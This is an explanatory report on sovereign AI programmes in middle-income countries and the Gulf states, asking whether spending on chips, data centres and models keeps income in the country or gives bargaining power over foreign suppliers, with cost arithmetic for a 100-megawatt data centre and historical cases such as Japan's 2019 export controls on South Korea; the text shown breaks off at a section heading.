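# Sovereign AI programmes in middle-income countries: do they secure a share of AI's value?

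## What is a sovereign AI programme, and which countries have one?

A sovereign AI programme is a government effort to own, control or secure reliable access to some of the chips, data centres, models, data and skills that artificial intelligence needs. Most such programmes date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the count in CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 16 governments backed projects of this kind in 2023, and by the middle of 2026 the number of countries had reached 67. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

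The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. American and Chinese firms have also developed nearly all the top-ranked models. Other countries buy, rent or borrow the computing power and models they use. Rich countries such as Japan have spent heavily to change that, and India, Brazil and Indonesia have spent smaller amounts. Whether this spending brings a country income or bargaining power depends on which parts of AI it has paid for.

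### The AI stack

People in AI policy call those parts a stack because each layer depends on the ones below it. The bottom layer is energy. Planners now measure the largest data centres in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). A government that wants its own computing capacity, usually called compute, therefore nearly always has to import the chips. Officials measure compute in chips, megawatts or GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour).

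A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips along with their power supply and cooling. A user can own one or rent computing time in someone else's through a cloud service. The very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

Models run on this hardware. Developers train a foundation model by passing a huge amount of text, images or other data through the chips for weeks or months. This sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developers or their customers can then adapt the model to many uses, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller collection, such as Indonesian text. Some companies keep the parameters to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download, run and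 modify. The remaining layers are data, which developers need at every stage, and applications, such as a chatbot for farmers or a program that reads X-rays.

*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) divides the stack differently, into eight layers that include internet connectivity, education and research, cybersecurity, and safety frameworks. However the stack is divided, strength at one layer does little to help a country at the next. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies will usually fill it with American chips, and CNAS concludes that this only moves the dependence from one layer to another.

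### What "sovereign" means

Governments use "sovereign" to mean at least three things: owning the capacity, having legal control over data and operations, and being free to change suppliers.

At its most extreme, ownership means an AI stack made entirely of domestic components. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls this the "harder" notion and judges it unfeasible for most countries. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that even the US and China cannot be fully self-sufficient because the supply chains are too entangled. It uses a looser definition of sovereign AI, as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests.

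Legal control is a narrower aim. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. A foreign court may therefore still be able to obtain a ministry's records from a local building if an American company runs it. Singh and Sengupta separate data localisation, which fixes where data is stored, from data sovereignty, which requires jurisdiction over the data and over the technology that stores and processes it. Cloud companies now sell products that address this concern. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, read such promises as an implicit admission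 that exposure to American law remains.

A country can be free to change suppliers without owning anything. Stanford HAI defines sovereignty similarly, as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them if necessary. Malaysia is the clearest case. It hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba, so it can leave either one, but Huynh (2026) observes in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this also puts infrastructure on Malaysian soil within reach of two foreign legal systems. The European Union has taken the opposite approach and proposed keeping foreign cloud providers out of sensitive work, which would raise costs. The United States promotes its own version of sovereignty. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told governments that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting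 the best of the American stack while their own companies developed theirs (Consensus Drift, *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*).

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, have tried to put the idea into a formula. They define sovereignty by four pillars: data (D), compute (C), control over models (M), and norms (N), by which they mean building local languages, values and cultural priorities into the systems. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1, and the total is a weighted sum:

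S = aD + bC + cM + dN, where a + b + c + d = 1.

Spending on each pillar raises its score, with diminishing returns. The score for models also gets a bonus proportional to the product of the data and compute scores (D × C), so a country that lacks either usable data or chips gets no bonus. The government divides a fixed budget among the pillars so that an extra unit of spending would do equal good in each. It also chooses how open to be to foreign technology, stopping where the gain from a little more openness equals the added risk. Applied to India, the analysis points to some strength in data, compute and norms, and weakness in models.

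The formula is useful for thinking about what to buy next, but it works less well as a measure because the weights reflect each government's own priorities, so two countries with identical assets can get different scores. It also leaves out the ability to switch suppliers, which is the main goal for a country like Malaysia.

Most analysts now accept that sovereignty comes in degrees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the phrase "partial sovereignty". *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes sovereignty as a balance between autonomy and interdependence.

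### Nvidia's sales pitch

Nvidia, which sells chips, did much to popularise the term "sovereign AI". In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he argued that countries needed their own AI infrastructure for the economic gains and to protect their culture. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," Huang said, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). Nvidia launched sovereign AI initiatives the same month.

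Meinhardt and colleagues call Huang and Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea of sovereign AI. It reportedly brings in around $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue, and they found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its name for ready-made AI data centres. Nvidia also has reason to seek government customers because some of its biggest buyers, the hyperscalers, are designing their own chips. When Huang criticised Britain in 2025 for lacking AI infrastructure, *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) called the remark "somewhat self-serving", because the chips would mostly be Nvidia's. The company now uses the word "sovereign" more cautiously, and by August 2026 it had changed the title of its blog post on the Dubai speech from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI".

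None of this makes Huang's argument wrong. It may help explain why so many governments have begun with hardware.

### Which countries, and how rich they are

The World Bank sorts economies every July by gross national income per person. From July 2026, lower-middle-income countries have $1,176 to $4,635 per person and upper-middle-income countries have $4,636 to $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). India is still lower-middle-income, according to Business Today's *World Bank rankings* (2026). Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and South Africa are upper-middle-income, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are high-income. These placings come from the previous year's World Bank list, but none of these countries is among the six that the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists as having changed group since.

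The Gulf states still belong in the comparison because their chip deals with the United States are the largest test so far of whether a country can gain a place in AI through trade, and because they have begun to finance computing in poorer countries. In February 2026 the Emirati state-owned group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules on data. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes the deal as a new phase in sovereign AI. Chatham House and others call both India and the Gulf states "middle powers", a label for countries of any income level that cannot match the United States or China in AI but still aim to influence it.

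India's main sovereign AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. It pays for shared computing capacity and supports private firms that build models for Indian languages.

The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and works mainly through state-owned companies and partnerships with American ones, including an agreement to host a large OpenAI data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia put its effort into one company, Humain, which it launched in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund.

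Brazil published a national AI plan in July 2024 that sets out public spending to 2028. Indonesia's best-known project is Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for Indonesian languages released in November 2024 by a partnership of public bodies and companies, including Nvidia. The Indonesian government has also considered a sovereign AI fund.

Malaysia opened a National AI Office in December 2024 and relies mainly on attracting foreign data centres. Kazakhstan launched a national supercomputer in 2025, after American export controls had delayed the chips. South Africa started later, in March 2026, when the University of Cape Town began the African Compute Initiative. The initiative will give researchers at several African universities shared use of GPU servers.

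### Counting the projects

The fullest survey is the CNAS index, described in the methodology paper *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). A project counts only if it has a documented government instrument, such as a law, contract or formal agreement, and a real contribution of money, land, computing time or similar resources. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The project must also have an explicit national purpose and have been announced or become active since December 2022. Computing equipment must be located in the country or region. CNAS leaves out the United States and China. It also leaves out regulation, so the regulatory oversight work that Stanford HAI singles out as Brazil's approach to sovereignty does not count.

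The index's first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's compilers. With data to June 2026, the total was 184, of which 59% were infrastructure projects, 32% models and 9% data. India had the most projects, with 11, while 40% of the countries had only one. Ten countries entered the index in the first half of 2026, including Ghana, Pakistan, Egypt and Papua New Guinea. CNAS describes all ten as lower- or middle-income, though the World Bank classes one of them, Uruguay, as high-income.

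Investment is far more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed government investment, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These figures combine announced plans with money already spent, so they are a better measure of ambition than of installed machines.

The most widely repeated finding, cited by Joshi and others, is that Nvidia supplied GPUs for 52% of the infrastructure projects in the April edition. That figure does not cover other types of project. By August the share was 45%. This could mean that governments are finding other suppliers, but many entries, including the Cape Town one, do not disclose which chips they use, and CNAS can count only what is disclosed. The true share may well be higher. More than three-fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four in five of those involve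 an American company.

### What governments say they want

CNAS lists a project only if it has at least one of three declared aims: economic opportunity, national security, or the preservation of culture and language. Chatham House adds better public services and the chance to exploit rivalry between the United States and China, and Stanford HAI adds the ability to regulate, but the first three aims recur almost everywhere.

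The broadest aim is income. Governments hope for local investment, jobs and higher productivity, and they want more of the profits from AI to stay in the country. Saudi Arabia's strategy, for example, set out to attract at least $20 billion in investment.

Security covers defence, intelligence and the risk that foreign providers might one day withdraw access to AI. CNAS attributes the growing number of models that countries train from scratch to this last worry. A programme's aims can conflict. For example, Stanford HAI warns that strict rules on keeping data in the country may strengthen a regulator but stifle innovation and even create new security weaknesses.

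Language and culture matter most where the leading models serve people badly. The Sahabat-AI models have the slogan "built by Indonesians for Indonesians", and India funds Bhashini, a translation platform meant to make online services usable in the country's many languages. Some governments have less benign reasons for wanting models that reflect national values. Chatham House found that non-democracies worry about what foreign models might tell their citizens, and it warns that a state can use its own AI capacity for surveillance and repression.

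## Who earns the money in AI, and what part can a middle-income country keep?

Governments hope to earn income from AI, but so far a few American companies have earned most of it. No company has done better than Nvidia, which took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), or 56 cents of every dollar of revenue.

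### From chips to applications

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, was 74.8% that quarter. The other 25.2%, about $29 billion, had to cover payments to the companies that make the chips, supply the memory and assemble the servers.

Cloud companies buy many of these chips and rent out time on them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at $670 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. *AI data centers*, a set of data pages from the research group Epoch AI, showed capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to overtake the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' returns will depend on what customers pay for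 computing time and how long the chips stay useful.

Model developers pay much of their revenue to the companies that supply their computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion in early 2026 and Anthropic's was $19 billion. Mistral, the leading French developer, was at $400 million and China's Z.ai at $53 million. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, most of it on rented cloud capacity.

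Much less is public about the income of application firms. Investors have favoured the layers beneath them. A category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance drew $143.2 billion of private investment in 2025, which was 42% of the total and far more than any other category. Applications are still the cheapest place for a firm in Jakarta or São Paulo to start, because it can rent a model and needs no chips of its own. But it pays for the model each time a customer uses the product, so part of its income goes abroad.

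Private investment gives some idea of where future profits will go. Of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI companies in 2025, $285.9 billion, or 83%, went to companies in the United States. India received $4.1 billion, a little over 1%. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are not among the top 15 countries, and Sweden made that list with just under $1 billion. These totals leave out government money, which matters most for China, where state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

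### A 100-megawatt data centre, line by line

Many governments try to get a share by attracting data centres. Suppose an American cloud company builds a 100-megawatt site in India, the only middle-income country among the ten that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled. That is large, but no longer large enough to train the most advanced models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A tenth of the $44 billion is $4.4 billion. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion, and the other $14 billion covers power and cooling equipment, the building, construction labour and land. The table below assumes that half of the $14 billion pays for equipment. The arithmetic for the later rows follows.

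| Item | Amount | Who receives most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $3.0 billion, again every few years | Nvidia and other foreign suppliers |
| Power and cooling equipment | $0.7 billion, once | Mostly foreign suppliers |
| Building, construction labour and land | $0.7 billion, once | Local firms, workers and landowners |
| Electricity | $59 million a year | Local power companies |
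| Permanent staff | $2.4 million a year | Local workers |
| Corporate tax, before any concession | About $20 million to $390 million a year | The Indian treasury |

On these assumptions local firms receive 16% of the capital cost. If they also supplied every transformer and cooling unit, they would receive 32%. Other breakdowns are similar. Bank of America's figures, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, put computing equipment at 80% of the cost, so local firms could get a fifth at most. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein put it at 58%. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems cost more in total. The server maker Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion per gigawatt in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, and the server racks account for about 69% of that.

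Much of the imbalance comes from Nvidia's margin. If $2 billion of the $3 billion hardware bill went to Nvidia, its gross profit would be about $1.5 billion, which is more than the whole budget for the building, land, power and cooling.

The local share also shrinks over time, because operators replace chips and servers every three to six years while the building lasts about fifteen. If the operator bought new hardware every four years at the same price, it would spend $9 billion on hardware over twelve years, and local firms' $0.7 billion would be about 7% of the total.

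Cheap labour and land do little to change this, since computing hardware costs about the same everywhere. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, found that even in the Emirates, building and running a data centre costs about as much as in the United States.

**Electricity.** Epoch AI models a typical American AI data centre on the assumption that the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. Over a year, that makes

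100 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 709,000 megawatt-hours.

At Epoch's American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill is $59 million. Foxconn's estimate for the newer systems works out at $130 million for the same capacity. A hot climate would also raise the bill. Power companies receive this money but spend part of it on fuel, which some countries import.

**Jobs.** OpenAI pitched the White House a five-gigawatt site with 80 employees per 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. A smaller site would probably need more people per megawatt, but 80 staff on $30,000 a year, a very good wage in India, would earn a total of $2.4 million a year. Construction employs far more people, but only for a couple of years.

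**Tax** is potentially the largest item and by far the least certain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. Epoch's model gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or $850 million, including a normal return on capital. If the company's deductible costs are roughly the same, its taxable profit is about $1.55 billion a year, and a 25% tax would raise about $390 million.

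However, the revenue estimate assumes that customers rent each Nvidia GB200 chip 70% of the time, at $10 an hour. At half that price, the profit falls to $350 million and the tax to about $90 million. The tax also depends on where the company records its profit, and multinationals often pay a local subsidiary its costs plus a fixed margin and book the rest elsewhere. With a 10% margin, the Indian subsidiary would report a profit of $85 million and owe about $21 million. Governments often waive even that tax. India has offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at more than half a billion dollars for a site like this one.

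India would keep roughly $80 million to $450 million a year from electricity, wages and tax, or 3% to 19% of the centre's revenue at the higher price. The lower end seems the better guide because it does not depend on the operator choosing to book its profits in India.

An Indian owner would keep the profit, but would also carry the risk that the price of computing time falls or the chips lose their value quickly. At $10 an hour the business would be very profitable, and at $5 it would still make money. But if the price were $5 and the chips lost their value after three years, Epoch's model would put the annual cost at about $1.3 billion, against revenue of $1.2 billion, and the owner would not cover its cost of capital. A government that builds its own data centre takes on the same risks.

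### Sovereignty as a product

Foreign vendors now sell governments packages that promise ownership or control. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer, and found that the companies mean quite different things by sovereignty. (Their institute has received money from four of the five, all but OpenAI, though this did not stop them from criticising the products.)

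Nvidia's "AI factory" comes closest to ownership. The buyer, often the national telecoms company, such as Ooredoo in Qatar or Telconet in Ecuador, gets chips, networking and software together, in some cases within 90 days. Nvidia is paid for the hardware, while the local company earns what it can by renting out computing time and so takes on the price risk described above. Switching to AMD or Intel chips is also hard, because it would mean rewriting a lot of code. Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue is forecast at $200 billion in the coming years.

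Cloud companies sell several versions of control over data and operations. In the cheapest, the American company owns and runs everything and adds software that keeps data in the country, so it collects all the fees. In another, a local company runs the service on American technology. France's S3NS, for example, belongs mostly to the defence group Thales and uses Google's cloud. The local company earns income from running the service, and foreign courts have less reach, but Google still gets paid for the technology. Amazon owns all of its European Sovereign Cloud, which employs only EU residents, so Europe gets the wages and Amazon keeps the profit.

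Some buyers want a system with no connection to the vendor's global network, usually for defence. Malaysia's DNeX has a partnership with Google for this kind of system. Sovereign clouds cost more and are more complicated to run than ordinary ones.

OpenAI does not offer ownership. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 projects by June 2026, about half of which included a data centre under its Stargate infrastructure project. Partner governments and companies help to finance computing capacity that can run OpenAI's models locally, and OpenAI adapts the models to local languages and needs. The partners cannot inspect or retrain the models. Meinhardt and colleagues expect the Stargate sites to serve only OpenAI's own models, which would leave the host with a data centre that has only one possible tenant. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did in Britain in 2026.

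Under these contracts, local developers who used to be last in line for chips can get computing time, and sensitive records can stay under local control. But most of the price of the hardware and software still goes abroad, and critics call the arrangement "sovereignty washing". Smaller national suppliers keep more of the money in the country, although they too depend on foreign chips and many adapt American open-weight models. A local firm that uses one of these models pays for the computing but not for the model.

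### The gain from using AI

The income of AI companies leaves out what AI is worth to the people who use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), cited by Stanford HAI, tried to measure this in the United States. They asked 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026 how much they would have to be paid to go without any generative AI tools for a month. The average among users in 2026 was $125, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users. That is up from $112 billion in 2025 and far more than American companies earn from generative AI.

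The median user asked for only $11.40, much less than the average, so a minority of heavy users account for most of the total. People's answers about hypothetical payments are a rough guide to value, though this design at least asked them to choose. The broad pattern fits older research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators historically keep only about 3% of the total gains from major technologies, and that most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices.

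A country can get that benefit without producing AI. If the Indian data centre leaves $100 million a year in the country, about 730,000 extra users would gain the same amount in total if they valued AI as much as the median American does. Indians have lower incomes and would probably name a lower price. At a tenth of the American figure, it would take 7.3 million users, about 0.5% of the population.

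Poorer countries use AI less, however. In Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, which Stanford HAI reproduces, the share of people who use AI correlates strongly with income per person. Nearly all of the thirty economies with the highest usage are rich, though Jordan is an exception at 27%. Usage is lowest in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. But income explains only part of the pattern. The UAE leads the world at 64%, while the United States, which produces most of the technology, is 24th at 28.3%.

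Business surveys show a much smaller gap. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents in developing markets, a group that includes India, Latin America and the Middle East, said their organisation used AI in at least one function, up from 49% in 2023 and equal to the global average. These answers are self-reported, and using AI in one function can mean very little. If both sets of numbers are roughly right, the companies that answer such surveys have adopted AI much faster than the population around them.

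How much a country gains from AI is less clear than how much it uses. In studies that Stanford HAI collected, AI made customer support staff about 15% more productive and software developers 26% more productive, and raised marketing teams' output by half. The evidence for whole economies is still early and mixed. Differences between rich and poor countries could push the gains in either direction. An hour of work saved is worth less where wages are low, but a chatbot may be worth more to a farmer who has no agronomist to call than to one who has several.

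### Own a share, or use it widely?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that rich democracies should host AI production, and much of their case also applies to India or Brazil. A host country can tax a data centre, inspect it and require its owner to work with local partners, all of which is harder when the company serves the country from abroad. Computing capacity may also attract researchers, whose discoveries then justify more investment. They also argue that if AI moves income from wages to company profits, a country with no AI companies or data centres could lose much of its tax base and gain nothing in its place.

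This last argument is the most serious one for a middle-income country, but it supports taxing AI income more than building data centres. The example above shows how little tax a data centre may pay when the operator books its profit elsewhere. A government can tax the sale of AI services to its residents wherever the servers are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a host country does not automatically control the models on foreign-run servers, and they advise against spending public money to subsidise such a profitable industry.

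The argument for cheap access and wide use is based on how much users gain from AI. It also has the better evidence at present, since the United States dominates AI production but most of its people do not use AI. On this view, a government with limited money should spend it on internet connections, training and applications in local languages rather than on chips.

That depends on AI staying cheap. Many people now use it free or nearly free while investors and cloud companies cover the cost. Companies that spend more than they earn will eventually want the money back. Competition between suppliers, including the makers of open-weight models, would keep prices down. If only one or two companies had models worth using, they could keep far more than 3% of the gains.

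Wide use of AI can also hurt workers. The estimate of $172 billion measures what users would pay to keep their tools and leaves out the losses of anyone whose job disappears because of them. In the United States, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. India earns much of its export income from software and office services, so it could gain from using AI but lose income as AI replaces that work. The more AI replaces such work, the stronger the case for owning some of the capital that earns the income instead.

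A country can own AI capital without building a data centre. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in one quarter through dividends and share buybacks. A Brazilian or Indian pension fund could receive part of such payouts by holding the stock, without the risk of running a data centre. Holding shares would not train engineers, though, or keep a ministry's records under local law.

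## When does owning AI capacity give a government bargaining power?

Besides seeking income, governments buy AI capacity in the hope that having their own chips or models will get them better terms from the foreign firms that supply the rest. Whether it does depends on what each side would lose if talks broke down. Even a large amount of equipment adds no bargaining power if it doesn't change those losses.

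### Dependence that runs one way

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1% of Germany's trade. Because a break in trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but little trouble in Germany, Bulgarian ministers had reason to please Berlin even without being threatened. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". Economists ignored the book when it came out, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but it founded geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade as a source of power.

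Hirschman mostly looked at pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks, such as the ones that carry payments and internet traffic. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Replacing a hub is hard because a rival has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at the same time. A government with legal authority over a hub can gather information on everyone who passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut someone out, the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

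A government can exploit its authority over a hub only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. The United States and its allies could both monitor and cut off users of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers. On the internet, American agencies could collect data from American technology companies but had no legal means to make those companies shut foreigners out. The European Union had some authority over SWIFT, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that it could act only when all its members agreed.

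The United States has both kinds of power in AI. The CLOUD Act gives it access to data, and export licences let it decide who gets advanced chips. Nvidia's chips, with the software that developers have written for them, are a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. A national data centre that uses them is not a hub, because hardly anyone abroad depends on it and those who do can rent computing time elsewhere.

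Using such power also tends to weaken it. In 2018 the American government cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers, and Beijing responded by reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman expect countries to stay in a network only as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

Japan used a position like this in July 2019, when its trade ministry tightened the licensing of three materials that South Korean manufacturers needed. These were photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning, and fluorinated polyimide. Japan supplied about 70% or more of the world's output of these products, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Exporters who had shipped under bulk licences had to apply for a separate licence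 for each contract and report who would use the material.

Tokyo gave security reasons. The Japanese think tank JIIA said the measure was meant to reduce the risk that sensitive materials would be passed on. But press reports linked it to a bitter dispute between the two countries over compensation for Koreans who had worked for Japanese companies during the Second World War.

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compares trade in the three materials with trade in products that the controls did not affect. It estimates that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 87.9%, but it finds no such drop for photoresist or polyimide. Yet Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2018 and only 32% of its hydrogen fluoride imports. Makioka and Zhang suggest that one reason for the difference is that Japan decided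 in December 2019 to allow three-year bulk licences for some photoresist shipments. Japan seems to have put the least pressure on photoresist, where it could have done the most damage but would also have hurt its own producers.

South Korea responded much as Farrell and Newman would expect. It bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan and more photoresist from Belgium, and in August 2019 the government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years for domestic production of strategic goods. Korean firms and Japanese firms with plants in South Korea raised their output of the three materials. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6%, and some of that may have gone on to South Korea, bypassing the controls.

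Japan's position suffered less than this suggests. After three years, South Korea's attempt to make its own materials had stalled and imports from Japan were rising again, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. In March 2023, after 44 months, Japan agreed to lift the curbs and Seoul dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023). The deal came during President Yoon Suk Yeol's visit to Japan, the first by a South Korean leader in 12 years, according to DW's *Japan ends export curbs on South Korea as relations thaw* (2023). Yoon wanted better relations anyway, so it is hard to say whether the controls won Japan anything.

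Japan later spent $6 billion on the same position, when the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024. In *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, Christoph (2026) argues that the purchase added little bargaining power, because export law already let Tokyo control what JSR sold abroad. In May 2026 the fund was reportedly considering selling JSR. Christoph sees this as a sign that Tokyo regards the company as an investment, though both interested buyers are Japanese and export law would apply to them too.

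### Splitting the gain from a deal

Economists call what a party gets if there is no deal its outside option. In a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side receives its outside option plus half of whatever the deal adds. For a government negotiating with an AI firm, that is

G = g + ½(V − g − f),

where V is the total the two can gain together, g is the government's outside option and f is the firm's.

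Suppose a deal is worth 100 in all. Without it, the government would get 10, and the firm would get 60 by building in another country. These outside options add up to 70, so the deal adds 30. Each side takes half of that, which leaves the government with 25 and the firm with 75. The table compares this with two ways the government's position could improve.

| | Government's option | Firm's option | What the deal adds | Government gets | Firm gets |
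|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Firm's option falls | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Government raises its own option | 30 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 65 |

The firm's outside option might fall because other countries run short of electricity or agree to stop undercutting each other with tax breaks. The government might raise its own option by building a data centre or training a model. That would raise its share from 25 to 35, so the project has to cost less than 10 to pay for itself through this deal alone. If it costs 15, the government also has to use it for something else or to get better terms in other negotiations. Raising the government's option above 40 would end the negotiation, because the two outside options would together be worth more than the deal.

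A government that needs the deal quickly, or has inexperienced negotiators, might get only a quarter of what the deal adds, rather than half. At the starting point it would then receive 17.5. If the firm's option fell to 20, the government would receive 27.5, a gain of 10, compared with 20 under an even split. If the government instead raised its own option to 30, it would receive 32.5, a gain of 15, compared with 10 under an even split. A weak negotiator therefore gains more than a strong one from improving its own alternative.

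A middle-income buyer can often change only its own alternative to the deal, not Nvidia's. The $2 billion that Nvidia might receive for a 100-megawatt data centre is less than 2% of its revenue in a single quarter. If one government refuses, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else, perhaps at the same price, so its alternative is nearly as good as the deal.

The other side must also believe that the government could use its alternative. Christoph recommends contracts with several vendors as a much cheaper alternative to building domestic capacity, but only if the buyer has tested moving its systems between them.

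### The obsolescing bargain

A firm's outside option can also get worse after it signs the deal. A mining company choosing between countries can demand low taxes, because it has several places to go and the host lacks the skill to dig the mine itself. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot take it away, so the government can raise taxes, impose new conditions or seize the mine. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In the table, the firm's option falls from 60 to 20 and the government's share rises from 25 to 45.

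The nationalisations of the early 1970s fitted the theory well, but later research gave it less support. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, reviewed the studies and concluded that bargains had seldom obsolesced. Stephen Kobrin, for example, found in 1987 that manufacturers mostly kept their bargaining power, especially in high technology. This was partly because their knowledge was harder to copy than a mine was to operate, and partly because they could keep the host country dependent on continuing investment. In Mexico, the government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and lost some of it once they had ties to local suppliers and could promise more technology.

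Even in mining, companies learned to protect themselves. Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got none.

Investors can also anticipate that a host may change the terms later, so they may stay away or ask for protection before investing. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* studies one remedy, the bilateral investment treaty, which prevents such changes. In its model, a few poor countries that sign treaties to attract investors can push all the others into signing too, leaving them all worse off. A tax holiday for foreign data centres, like India's, has a similar effect if the government cannot easily withdraw it, because it gives away in advance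 the tax that Vernon expected a host to raise later.

### Why data centres age badly as hostages

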